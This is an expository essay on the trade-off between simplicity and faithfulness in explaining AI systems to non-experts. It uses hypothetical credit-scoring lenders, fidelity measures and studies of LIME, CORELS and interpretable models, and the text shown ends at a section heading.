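# Simple or Faithful: Explaining Complex AI Systems to People Who Are Not Experts

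## A dilemma about explaining complex AI systems

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the workings and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. These systems range from credit scores and film recommenders to language models. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021), a survey of earlier surveys, defined explainability as giving insights to a particular audience to meet a need. Audiences vary widely and include data scientists, doctors and other specialists, and the people a decision affects. Most people in that last group have no technical training, which creates a dilemma for the field. A system simple enough for them to follow seems to need no explanation, while an accurate explanation of a complicated system seems to be readable only by experts.

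### Two lenders

Imagine a lender that uses a three-line points card to decide on loans. An applicant gets 9 points for any past payment 30 or more days late, and 1 point for each tenth of their credit limit in use. Applicants aged 52 or older have 2 points taken off. The lender refuses anyone with 10 or more points.

The card is partly invented, but the three lines above come from a five-line card that Chi and Birbil (2026) computed from the records of 150,000 borrowers in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*. On the full card, a score of 9 or less corresponds to an estimated 2.8% risk of serious delinquency within two years, and a score of 10 to 14 corresponds to a risk of 14%.

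Suppose a 40-year-old applicant has one late payment on record and uses four tenths of her credit limit. She scores 13, and the lender refuses her. With the card in hand, she can redo the sum. If the late payment is a clerical error, she can show that her true score is 4. If it is real, she can see that paying her balance down to almost nothing would bring her score to 9 and get her the loan. A loan officer can work the card by hand and notice that it has no line for income. If the officer knows that the applicant's salary has just doubled, he or she can weigh this separately without counting it twice. An engineer can compare each line with repayment records and ask whether age belongs on the card.

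The second lender uses decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a late payment on record and, if so, whether more than half the credit limit is in use. Every path ends at a "leaf" holding a decision to lend or refuse. One small tree is about as easy to follow as the card, but this lender has a hundred different trees and goes with the majority decision. Such a collection is usually called an ensemble, or a forest. Models of this kind are common in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, reports that gradient boosting, which usually combines many small trees, made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than any other type of model.

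Suppose the second lender hands over all hundred trees. If each is three questions deep, they contain up to 700 questions. The applicant can trace her own path through every tree, answer 300 questions, and confirm that 58 trees end in "refuse" and 42 in "lend". But she cannot easily find out what to change. She needs nine trees to switch to "lend", and a lower balance may help her in some trees and hurt her in others. The loan officer cannot tell by reading the trees whether a higher income generally helps, because it may help or hurt depending on the applicant's other details. The engineer can learn more by running the forest on thousands of made-up applicants. But Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) proved in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* that even checking whether a single tree always agrees with a given forest is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

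### The argument in four premises

The contrast between the lenders generalises into an argument.

1. A system that its users can follow needs no separate explanation.
2. A fully faithful explanation of a complex system is about as complex as the system.
3. Only experts can follow so complex an explanation.
4. An explanation made simpler departs from the system, and the departure defeats its purpose.

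The conclusion is that where people need explanation most, non-experts get none that is both simple and faithful. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system does, which depends on whether it is true and how much of the system it covers. It is simple if a particular reader can understand it with little effort, given what that reader already knows.

The card is the obvious case to consider for the first premise. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that models built for people to follow provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute because each explanation is the model itself.

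Rudin also gives a short argument for the second premise. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses a similar argument to prove that any explanation simpler than the model has some error, where a model's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) starts from the same principle.

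Vidal and colleagues took forests of ten shallow trees, with about 51 leaves in total, and computed the smallest single tree that gives the same output as the forest on every possible input. Across six datasets, that tree had 227 leaves on average. On data from the American credit-scoring company FICO, though, it had only 39, fewer than the 47 in the forest it replaced. So "about as complex" covers a wide range, and some systems are more complex than they need to be. The premise is safest for a system that cannot be simplified any further.

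The third premise has weaker support. According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), existing methods produce technical explanations that are meant for experts and unsuitable for laypeople. Cartwright, in an essay for the OECD, similarly complains that tools such as decision trees cope badly as software grows more complex. Both claims are about existing tools, so they don't show how much a motivated lay reader could follow with a better tool or more time.

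The fourth premise contains two claims, and the first nearly follows from premise 2. The second, that the departure defeats the purpose, needs its own argument. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a person who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has no good reason to trust the explanation or the model. This argument is persuasive for someone deciding whether to rely on a particular verdict, but less clearly right for someone with a more modest purpose, such as finding out what to do before applying again. How much the departure matters depends on the kind of explanation and what the reader wants from it.

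### Kinds of system, kinds of explanation

A transparent system is one whose full workings are open to inspection, whether or not a given person can follow them. The second lender's forest is transparent once the lender has handed over the trees. An opaque system is closed to inspection. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is opaque because its formula is proprietary. The popular term "black box" covers both secrecy and complexity. Rudin uses it for proprietary functions and for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend. Secrecy is an obstacle in practice. In the Bank of England survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of it, largely because they got it from outside suppliers. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but the dilemma would remain.

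A neural network passes its input, as numbers, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that control the arithmetic, called parameters, come from training on examples and are not written by a programmer. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a widely used network for labelling images, has about 50 million parameters and carries out about 10 billion operations on a single picture. Anyone can read the whole list of parameters. It would be a complete account of the network, but almost useless to a person who wanted to know why the network mistook a husky for a wolf.

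An explanation can be global, covering the system's behaviour on all inputs, or local, covering a single decision. The first lender's card is a global explanation, while "9 points for the late payment and 4 for your balance make 13" is a local one. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, argue that banks need both, because checking a whole model for bias requires a global explanation and a refused customer needs to know which of their own characteristics counted against them. A lender using a points card can get the local explanation from the global one by adding up the applicant's points, but this does not work with a forest, because a feature's effect on one applicant can differ from its average effect.

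One way to explain the forest is to show people a surrogate model, which is a simpler model trained to imitate it. The second lender might train one small tree on the forest's outputs and show that to customers. Vidal and colleagues tried something similar when they removed from their exact trees every split that no longer separated any of the training data. The pruned trees had about 33 leaves on average and were almost as accurate as the forests (80.3% against 80.4%). But they were no longer guaranteed to agree with the forests on cases unlike those in the data, and applicants with unusual cases might be the ones who ask for an explanation.

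A surrogate can also be local. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records what the complex model outputs for each. It then fits a short weighted sum to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

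L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where L measures how far *g* strays from the complex model *f* in the neighbourhood π of the case at hand, and Ω measures how complex *g* is. The dilemma is visible in the formula: lowering one term tends to raise the other. Restricting the comparison to a neighbourhood eases the conflict, since a complicated model may behave quite simply near any one case, though Ribeiro and colleagues warn that where it does not, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

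LIME produces a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input feature contributed to a decision. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the attribution shows sneezing and headache as evidence for that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The finance industry mostly uses attribution. The Bank of England found that 81% of firms using AI used some explainability method, and the two most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of the features, and Shapley values, which measure a feature's impact across all possible combinations of features.

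A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 and who learns that £45,000 would have got her the loan. They proposed this form because conveying the internal state of a large model to a layperson is "extremely challenging", and a counterfactual does not require it. In their view, counterfactuals can help the person affected to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

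This challenges premise 4 more seriously than a surrogate does. The sentence about £45,000 can be entirely true of the model even though it leaves nearly everything out. An applicant who wants to know what to aim for may lose little from that omission, if she can reach a higher income. But if she suspects that her age counted against her, she may lose a great deal, because she can't learn from a true sentence about income whether age mattered too.

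### Dyson's law and Gilpin's curve

In *The Third Law*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) proposed a related law of artificial intelligence, that no system is both simple enough to understand and complicated enough to behave intelligently. Dyson credits the mathematician John von Neumann with an idea close to premise 2, that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself.

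Dyson's law is stronger than the dilemma, and Dyson gives little argument for it. Under the law, nobody can understand an intelligent system, whereas the dilemma allows that experts may understand what other people cannot. The law also concerns only intelligent systems, but a hundred small decision trees are already too much for a loan applicant to understand, and nobody would call them intelligent. Dyson points out a loophole, which is that people can build a thing without understanding it. This makes the explanation problem pressing, since lenders and hospitals can use such systems before anyone can explain them.

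Gilpin and colleagues treat the matter as one of degree. They score an explanation on interpretability, which is how well a person can understand it, and on completeness, which is how accurately it describes the system's operation. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They agree that the most accurate explanations are hard to read and that the most readable ones often have little predictive power. They also think it is unethical to increase trust by offering a simplified description whose limitations users cannot understand. They propose that a method should offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and that researchers should judge it along the whole curve from most interpretable to most complete. For the second lender, the curve might run from one counterfactual sentence, through a list of scored features and a small surrogate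 tree, to the hundred trees themselves. A method that stays fairly accurate as its explanations get shorter is better than one that does not, even if both look equally good at one length.

That is a sensible way to compare methods, and it shows that there are more than two options. But the dilemma remains, because even a smooth curve may have no point where the explanation is both easy enough for the applicant to understand and faithful enough for what she wants to do with it.

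### The separate claim about accuracy

The dilemma is about how well an explanation matches a model, regardless of how well the model predicts the world. A forest that predicted defaults badly would be just as hard to explain as one that predicted them well. People often confuse the dilemma with the claim that accurate models must be opaque, in the looser sense of "too complicated to follow". Rudin shows that the two are separate, since she calls that claim a myth and yet insists that explanations of black boxes must be wrong.

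Whether the accuracy claim is true still affects how often the dilemma arises. If the card predicts defaults as well as the forest does, the second lender can switch to a card that its customers can read. If the forest predicts much better, switching means more bad loans or more refusals of people who would have repaid, so the lender has a reason to keep a model that its customers cannot follow.

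## What makes an explanation faithful and what makes it simple

Faithfulness and simplicity each cover more than one property. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) split faithfulness into soundness and completeness, because a designer can change one without changing the other. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system. Their shorthand for soundness is "nothing but the truth", and for completeness, "the whole truth". The terms come from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if every statement it can generate is true, and complete if it can generate every true statement.

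If a recommender works by adding up weighted features, but its designers explain it with a few simple rules that it does not use, the explanation loses soundness. If they instead list only a few of the similar users behind a recommendation, the explanation loses completeness, even though every user listed influenced the recommendation.

Other researchers divide these properties differently. Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" to cover both soundness and completeness. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists twelve properties of a good explanation and calls soundness "correctness". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists four properties, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lists seven. Both lists combine soundness and completeness under fidelity.

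### A lender with four questions

A third, hypothetical lender asks only four yes-or-no questions. Does the applicant have (A) a steady job, (B) a year without late payments, (C) a home of their own and (D) savings? The lender approves anyone with both A and B or both C and D. Seven of the 16 possible sets of answers lead to a loan. Four sets include A and B and four include C and D, but one set includes A, B, C and D and so belongs to both groups.

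Suppose the lender announces a simpler rule to the public. The usual score for such a rule is its fidelity, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes as the degree to which an explanation can mimic the model's decisions. Here, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule and the model agree.

| Announced rule | Agreement on all 16 applicants | On the 4 with A and B | On the 4 with C and D |
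|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve if A | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Approve if A and B | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Approve if (A and B) or (C and D) | 16 | 4 | 4 |

"Approve if A" is wrong about five applicants. Three have a job but do not get the loan, and two have no job but get it because they have a home and savings. "Approve if A and B" is wrong about three, all of whom have a home and savings.

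A rule that refuses everyone scores 9 out of 16, so a fidelity of 11 out of 16 is less impressive than it looks. The scores also count each combination of answers once, although some combinations are more common than others among real applicants. If 40 of every 100 applicants had a home and savings but not both A and B, the rule "approve if A and B" would have a fidelity of 60% instead of 81%.

An overall score can also hide a group for whom the rule works badly. Changing the rule from "approve if A" to "approve if A and B" raises agreement from 11 to 13 overall, but lowers it from 2 to 1 among applicants with a home and savings. Subhash and colleagues call it "homogeneity" when explanations are equally good across groups, and point out that this becomes a question of fairness when the groups differ by a sensitive characteristic. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly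 faithful everywhere, so they also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, and separately for different kinds of input.

### A short explanation that is true

Suppose the lender announces no rule but writes to the four applicants who have both A and B: "We approved you because you have A and B." The statement is sound, since it is true of all four, but it is incomplete, since nobody could learn from it that a home and savings would also have been enough.

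The rule "approve if A and B" mentions the same two features but is wrong about three people, because it also implies that the lender refuses everyone else. So an explanation can be both short and sound if it is limited to a narrower claim. One way to check the soundness of a longer explanation is to split it into single claims and check each one. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does this for written explanations of a medical model.

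Two features are enough to explain any single decision by this lender. An approved applicant has A and B, or C and D. A refused applicant lacks at least one feature from each pair, so an explanation such as "you have neither a steady job nor a home" is sufficient whatever the other two answers are. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed a measure of this kind called effective complexity, which is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must stay fixed for the prediction to stay nearly the same while all the others vary. Here it is two for each decision, although describing the whole lender takes all four features.

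Completeness therefore depends on what one is trying to explain. *Why Not?* (2026), a paper on automated mission planning, applies the term to single answers. It requires that the reasons in an explanation together establish the result, and that no smaller set of them would. "Because you have A and B" meets both requirements as an explanation of one approval, but as an explanation of how the lender decides, it leaves out half of the rule.

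Researchers often test an explanation by changing the input and watching the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses two common versions of this test. The sufficiency test keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The comprehensiveness test removes those parts and checks whether the prediction changes. For three of the four applicants, "because you have A and B" passes both tests. The fourth applicant has all four features and would still get the loan without A and B, because she has a home and savings. For her, the explanation passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. She would be mistaken if she took the letter to mean that the lender would have refused her without A and B.

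Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 sources that proposed ways to measure explanations, and 75 of them included some version of a test that removes or restores features in order of importance. The tests are easy to run on yes-or-no answers but harder to trust on text or images, where deleting a part can leave an input unlike anything in the model's training data. For that reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input and the changes are of a kind that the model's training covered.

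### Matching the answers without matching the reasoning

A rule that matches the lender's decisions on all 16 applicants may still misdescribe how the lender's software works. The rule "approve anyone who has A or C, and A or D, and B or C, and B or D" gives the same answer as the original for every applicant, but a program that follows it takes different steps from one that follows the original.

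*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* accordingly divides completeness in two. Output-completeness is agreement with the model's outputs, and reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A loan applicant may not need the intermediate steps, but an engineer who has to repair the software does. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, the distinction would be unnecessary, but the two versions of the lender's rule show how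 the assumption can fail.

An explanation can even get worse as its score for agreement improves. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a small decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists had written a passage in a twelfth-century bible. They could read the true rules off the tree, so they could check an explanation against them. They then explained one of the tree's decisions with LIME, the method that fits a simple weighted sum around a single case. When they overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value, LIME's own measure of fit rose from 0.13 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the explanation was now wrong about which features counted for the decision and which against.

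*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which is closer to what people want from explanations. For example, suppose a lender approves an applicant who has A, B and C. An observer who knows only that she was approved cannot tell what would happen if she sold her home. An observer who is also given the explanation "because you have A and B" can predict that she would still get the loan, but not what would happen if she missed a payment, because that depends on the part of the rule that the explanation leaves out.

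### Accuracy about the world, and plausibility

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model, even where the model is wrong about the world. Suppose the applicants who would repay a loan are exactly those with a steady job. "Approve if A" would then predict repayment perfectly, while the lender's own rule would be right about only 11 of the 16 applicants. But "approve if A" would still be a poor explanation of the lender's decisions, and a woman with a steady job whom the lender refused could not use it to find out why.

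*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns against confusing an accurate description of how a model decides with a good argument for the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not grade faithfulness by comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people. A wrong decision needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does, and probably more, since somebody may want to contest it.

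Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose an applicant has no job but has a clean payment record, a home and savings, and the lender tells him it approved his loan because of his payment record. He would probably believe it, since lenders care about payment records. But the explanation is false, because he would have got the loan with any number of late payments.

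Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these explanations than without them, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. Yet every explanation would be false, because the highlighted words and marks had no special role in the answers. Good results for users are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

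Faithfulness is also hard to judge by looking at an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks strange, a person cannot tell whether the explanation method failed or the model's reasoning was strange. Someone who blames the method may keep trusting a faulty model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers can be coherent and still misleading. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

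People can still help test faithfulness. Researchers can ask them to predict the system's next decision from an explanation, then check the predictions against what the system does. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing, whereas asking people if an explanation looks right measures its plausibility.

### Measuring simplicity

Subhash and colleagues define complexity by mental effort, but they concede that the formulas in the literature all measure size in some form. The formulas that Dembinsky and colleagues collected include counts of the leaves on a tree, the rules in a list, the features with a score above some threshold, the words in a text and the bytes in a file.

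Even measures of size can give different results. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. The two versions of the lender's rule have the same four features, so they tie on a count of features, but the original has the shorter description because it mentions each feature once and the other version mentions each one twice.

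The number of new concepts in an explanation depends on who reads it, unlike the number of features or words. Suppose the lender's staff call anyone with a home and savings "asset-backed", and shorten the rule to "approve if A and B, or if asset-backed". A loan officer who uses the term every day will find this easier than the original, but an applicant has to learn what "asset-backed" means and remember it while reading the rest.

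Familiar vocabulary works in the same way. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, illustrate this with the string "CIAFBINSA". A reader who recognises the three American agencies has only three things to remember, while a reader who has never heard of them has to remember nine letters.

### What a new concept costs

Lage and colleagues also ran experiments to find out which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines to recommend to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. They gave everyone a dictionary that listed, for example, bagels, rice and pasta as grains. Participants used the rules for three tasks: predicting a recommendation, checking one, and deciding whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether the recommendation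 was right.

Some participants saw rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines. Others saw sets with 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, where a concept was a combination of conditions that could recur in several rules. A third group saw sets in which the same conditions appeared two to five times. Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, for both foods and medicines. Each extra line added about 1 second, but this effect was statistically significant for only one of the two. Repetition had no significant effect on time. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, and Lage and colleagues attributed this to their instructions, which asked people to be fast but accurate.

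People worked more slowly when a concept had its own name and definition than when the same conditions were written out in the rules, even though the names made the rules shorter. The difference was about 8 seconds with foods and 13 seconds with medicines. The researchers had expected the names to make people faster. If written-out conditions also work better for loans, an applicant would do better with "a home and savings" than with "asset-backed".

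The comparison of 6 seconds with 1 probably overstates the difference between concepts and lines, because participants had to work through every new concept but could skip lines that did not apply. The results also come from fairly capable readers. Only 367 of the 900 people who signed up met the conditions for inclusion, mainly because so many others failed the practice questions. The aliens were meant to remove differences in prior knowledge, so the experiments measured how much a concept slows a newcomer, but not how much less it slows someone who already knows it.

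Gauderis and colleagues have since given a mathematical account of that difference. They work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to break a neural network down into parts that people can understand. Their measure of how long an explanation is has two terms:

L(*M*, *I*) = L_rep(*M*) + L_int(*M*, *I*).

Here *M* is the model, divided into parts in a particular way, and *I* is the interpretation, which assigns human concepts to the parts. L_rep is the length of the description of the parts and how they connect, and it depends only on the model. L_int is the length of the description that matches the parts to concepts, and it grows with the distance between what the parts do and the concepts the reader already has. The sum of L_rep and L_int is provably an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation.

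A more compact way of dividing up the model therefore gives a simpler explanation only if it reduces L_rep by at least as much as it raises L_int. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the term "asset-backed" shortens a rule by 3 units. The loan officer already knows the term, so the rule becomes 3 units simpler for her. If the applicant needs 5 units to learn it, the same rule becomes 2 units harder for him.

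This is a theory that Gauderis and colleagues do not test on human readers. They note that researchers have made most of their progress on L_rep, because rearranging a model is easier than working out which concepts suit people. The hope that compact descriptions will also be readable rests on a conjecture, "explanatory optimism", that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has real knowledge of its subject. The formal results do not depend on this conjecture, but the method's usefulness in practice may well depend on it.

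### A different trade-off for each reader

The rule "Approve if A and B" agrees with the lender on 13 of the 16 applicants no matter who reads it, but some people find it harder to understand than others. An explanation that a loan officer finds easy may be too hard for an applicant. Gilpin and colleagues' curve, which runs from the most readable explanations to the most complete, is therefore different for each reader.

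Readers also want different things from an explanation. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant who wants to know what to change with a scientist studying a model of how proteins interact. The applicant needs a short list on which every item is right, because acting on a wrong one would waste effort, and so should give up completeness before soundness. The scientist has time to go through a long list and discard the false leads, but does not want to miss a real one, and so may prefer to give up soundness first.

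This shows that the second premise of the dilemma, that a fully faithful explanation is about as complex as the system, concerns length, while the third, that only experts can follow such an explanation, concerns effort. A longer explanation usually takes more effort to follow, but how much more depends on which of its concepts the reader already knows, and a reader can learn new ones.

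## Whether a simple system needs an explanation

The first premise of the dilemma is that a system its users can follow needs no separate explanation. This is true by definition if following a system means being able to answer any question about it. The remaining question is whether any useful system is that easy to follow. A lender, for example, would need a model that is accurate enough to use and simple enough for its customers and staff to interpret correctly.

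### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop explaining complicated models after the fact and instead build interpretable ones, whose form is restricted so that people can read them. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary rearrest score that requires more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules and found a list of just three. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

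A defendant can check his prediction against these rules in seconds. A judge can see that the rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge and can weigh it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

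CORELS weighs accuracy against length. Among all possible rule lists *f*, it looks for the one that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × size(*f*),

where size is the number of rules and λ is the price of each one. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 case in 100. LIME's formula has a similar form, but LIME penalises the complexity of an explanation, while CORELS penalises the complexity of the model itself.

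COMPAS is limited evidence about complexity because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that three public rules can match a long secret questionnaire, but not that they can match a forest of a hundred trees. Rudin claims more broadly that simple and complicated methods usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and payment records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained more by reading their models, finding errors in the data and training again, so in that case readability improved accuracy.

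Rudin also has a general reason to expect good simple models. For any task, many models perform almost equally well, and at least one of them is typically simple. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) discusses this as the "Rashomon set" argument. If it is right, a lender that uses a random forest has probably not looked hard enough for a scorecard. Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

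### How much accuracy simple models lose

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that on almost 70% of datasets, a more explainable model could replace a complex one without losing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) repeats the figure. It comes from a study by researchers at the business school INSEAD and Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, which covered 90 datasets from areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction. Each dataset was a table with a yes-or-no outcome to predict.

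The simple models in the study were decision trees, rule sets and weighted sums with at most seven parts. The complex ones were trees, rule sets and sums with more than 50 parts, as well as random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which can separate two groups with a curved boundary. The researchers kept a quarter of each dataset out of training and used it to compare the best simple model with the best complex one.

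The detailed results do not support the claim of no loss. The best complex model beat the best simple one on 62 of 90 datasets (69%), measured by a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The loss from using a simple model was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and on a few others the simple model was far ahead. Complex models had a bigger advantage where a straight boundary could not separate the two outcomes, and a smaller one where the data were noisy. Starting with a simple model and then checking what a complex one would add is good advice for a lender, but the lender can't assume that the complex model will add nothing.

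How much accuracy a simple model loses also depends on how one measures it. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained simple and complex models to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing and expensive houses in King County, Washington. In both cases, the overall accuracy of the best simple model was within about one percentage point of the best complex model's. But the housing models were meant to help tax assessors who could visit only a quarter of the houses, so only the quarter that a model ranked highest mattered. In that quarter, 85% of the best complex model's choices were correct, compared with 78% of the best simple model's. The same measure showed no gap for the students.

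Newer interpretable models have come close to the accuracy of complex ones on data in tables. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network with interpretable features that matched XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, on two datasets and fell slightly behind it on four. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) starts from a large model trained in advance to handle new tables. The interpretable versions make each prediction by weighting known cases, and across 55 datasets their accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of a version without this restriction.

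Some models are interpretable only in a looser sense than a list of seven rules. For example, if a model compared a loan applicant with past borrowers, she could find out which borrowers it used and how much each one counted. But if the model measured similarity using 512 numbers computed by a neural network, with no everyday meaning, she could not tell why it rated those borrowers as similar to her.

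Finding a good simple model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Among the seven methods for yes-or-no predictions, it found no stable ranking and no reliable way to predict from a dataset's properties which method would do best. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. The study did not include complex models, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a simple one. It suggests, however, that a lender would have to try several methods before concluding that no simple model is good enough.

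### Images and language

All these comparisons used tabular data, and Rudin's claim is also mainly about structured data. She thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. INSEAD Knowledge concedes that a complex model may sometimes be the only feasible option for face detection, medical images and generative systems such as ChatGPT.

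Crook and colleagues point out that in a table of loans, somebody has already chosen meaningful columns, such as income and late payments, whereas an image arrives as pixels and a text as fragments of words. Researchers spent decades trying to design useful features for images and text by hand, without enough success, even though almost everyone can recognise a face or follow a conversation. Deep neural networks did much better by learning their own features, which are complex and spread across many parts of the network. Crook and colleagues conclude that some fields probably contain patterns too complex for a simple model to learn.

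This argument rests on past failures, so it cannot rule out a simple model that nobody has found. But the Rashomon set argument is weak for language, because the models known to write fluently are all very large. Some researchers now train small language models with nearly all their weights set to zero so that people can trace how they work, but even these are much more complicated than a points card. Switching to a simple model is therefore not yet an option for a chat assistant.

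### Transparent models that people cannot follow

In credit scoring, a simple model may well be accurate enough, but people may still be unable to follow it. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, observes that most philosophers have written about why models such as neural networks are hard to interpret, and examines simple models instead. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension.

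Sokol and Vogt give the example of a decision tree that has grown too large. A tree ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves. It is just as open to inspection as a small tree, but nobody could keep it all in mind. Another example is a short weighted sum whose features mean nothing to a reader. If a neural network has turned a photograph into a set of numbers, knowing that the third number has a weight of 0.8 doesn't help. Sokol and Vogt also point out that people who call a model interpretable usually have in mind a reader with technical training and knowledge of the field, so a model that its engineers understand may make no sense to anyone else.

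They deal with the large tree by extracting an explanation from it. An applicant's case passes through only ten of the 1,023 questions, so a program can print those ten as a rule. It can also produce a counterfactual by comparing her leaf with a neighbouring one. Both explanations are true of the tree because they come directly from its structure. Rudin likewise allows that a logical model can be large while each explanation it provides is small. A transparent system may therefore need a separate explanation, which can still be exact.

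Even a very small model leaves some questions open. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, lists several things that a model does not display, including the relative importance of its features and the training cases that influenced it most. On the first lender's card, using the whole credit limit adds 10 points and a late payment adds 9, even though the late payment looks like the heaviest penalty. Which line causes more refusals depends on how many applicants have late payments and how many have high balances, which the card does not show.

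People also couldn't tell from the card whether it treats ethnic groups fairly. It has no line for ethnicity, but Leblanc points out that harmless-looking features can carry the same information as a sensitive one. Checking whether the card is fair requires statistics on actual applicants.

### What people misread

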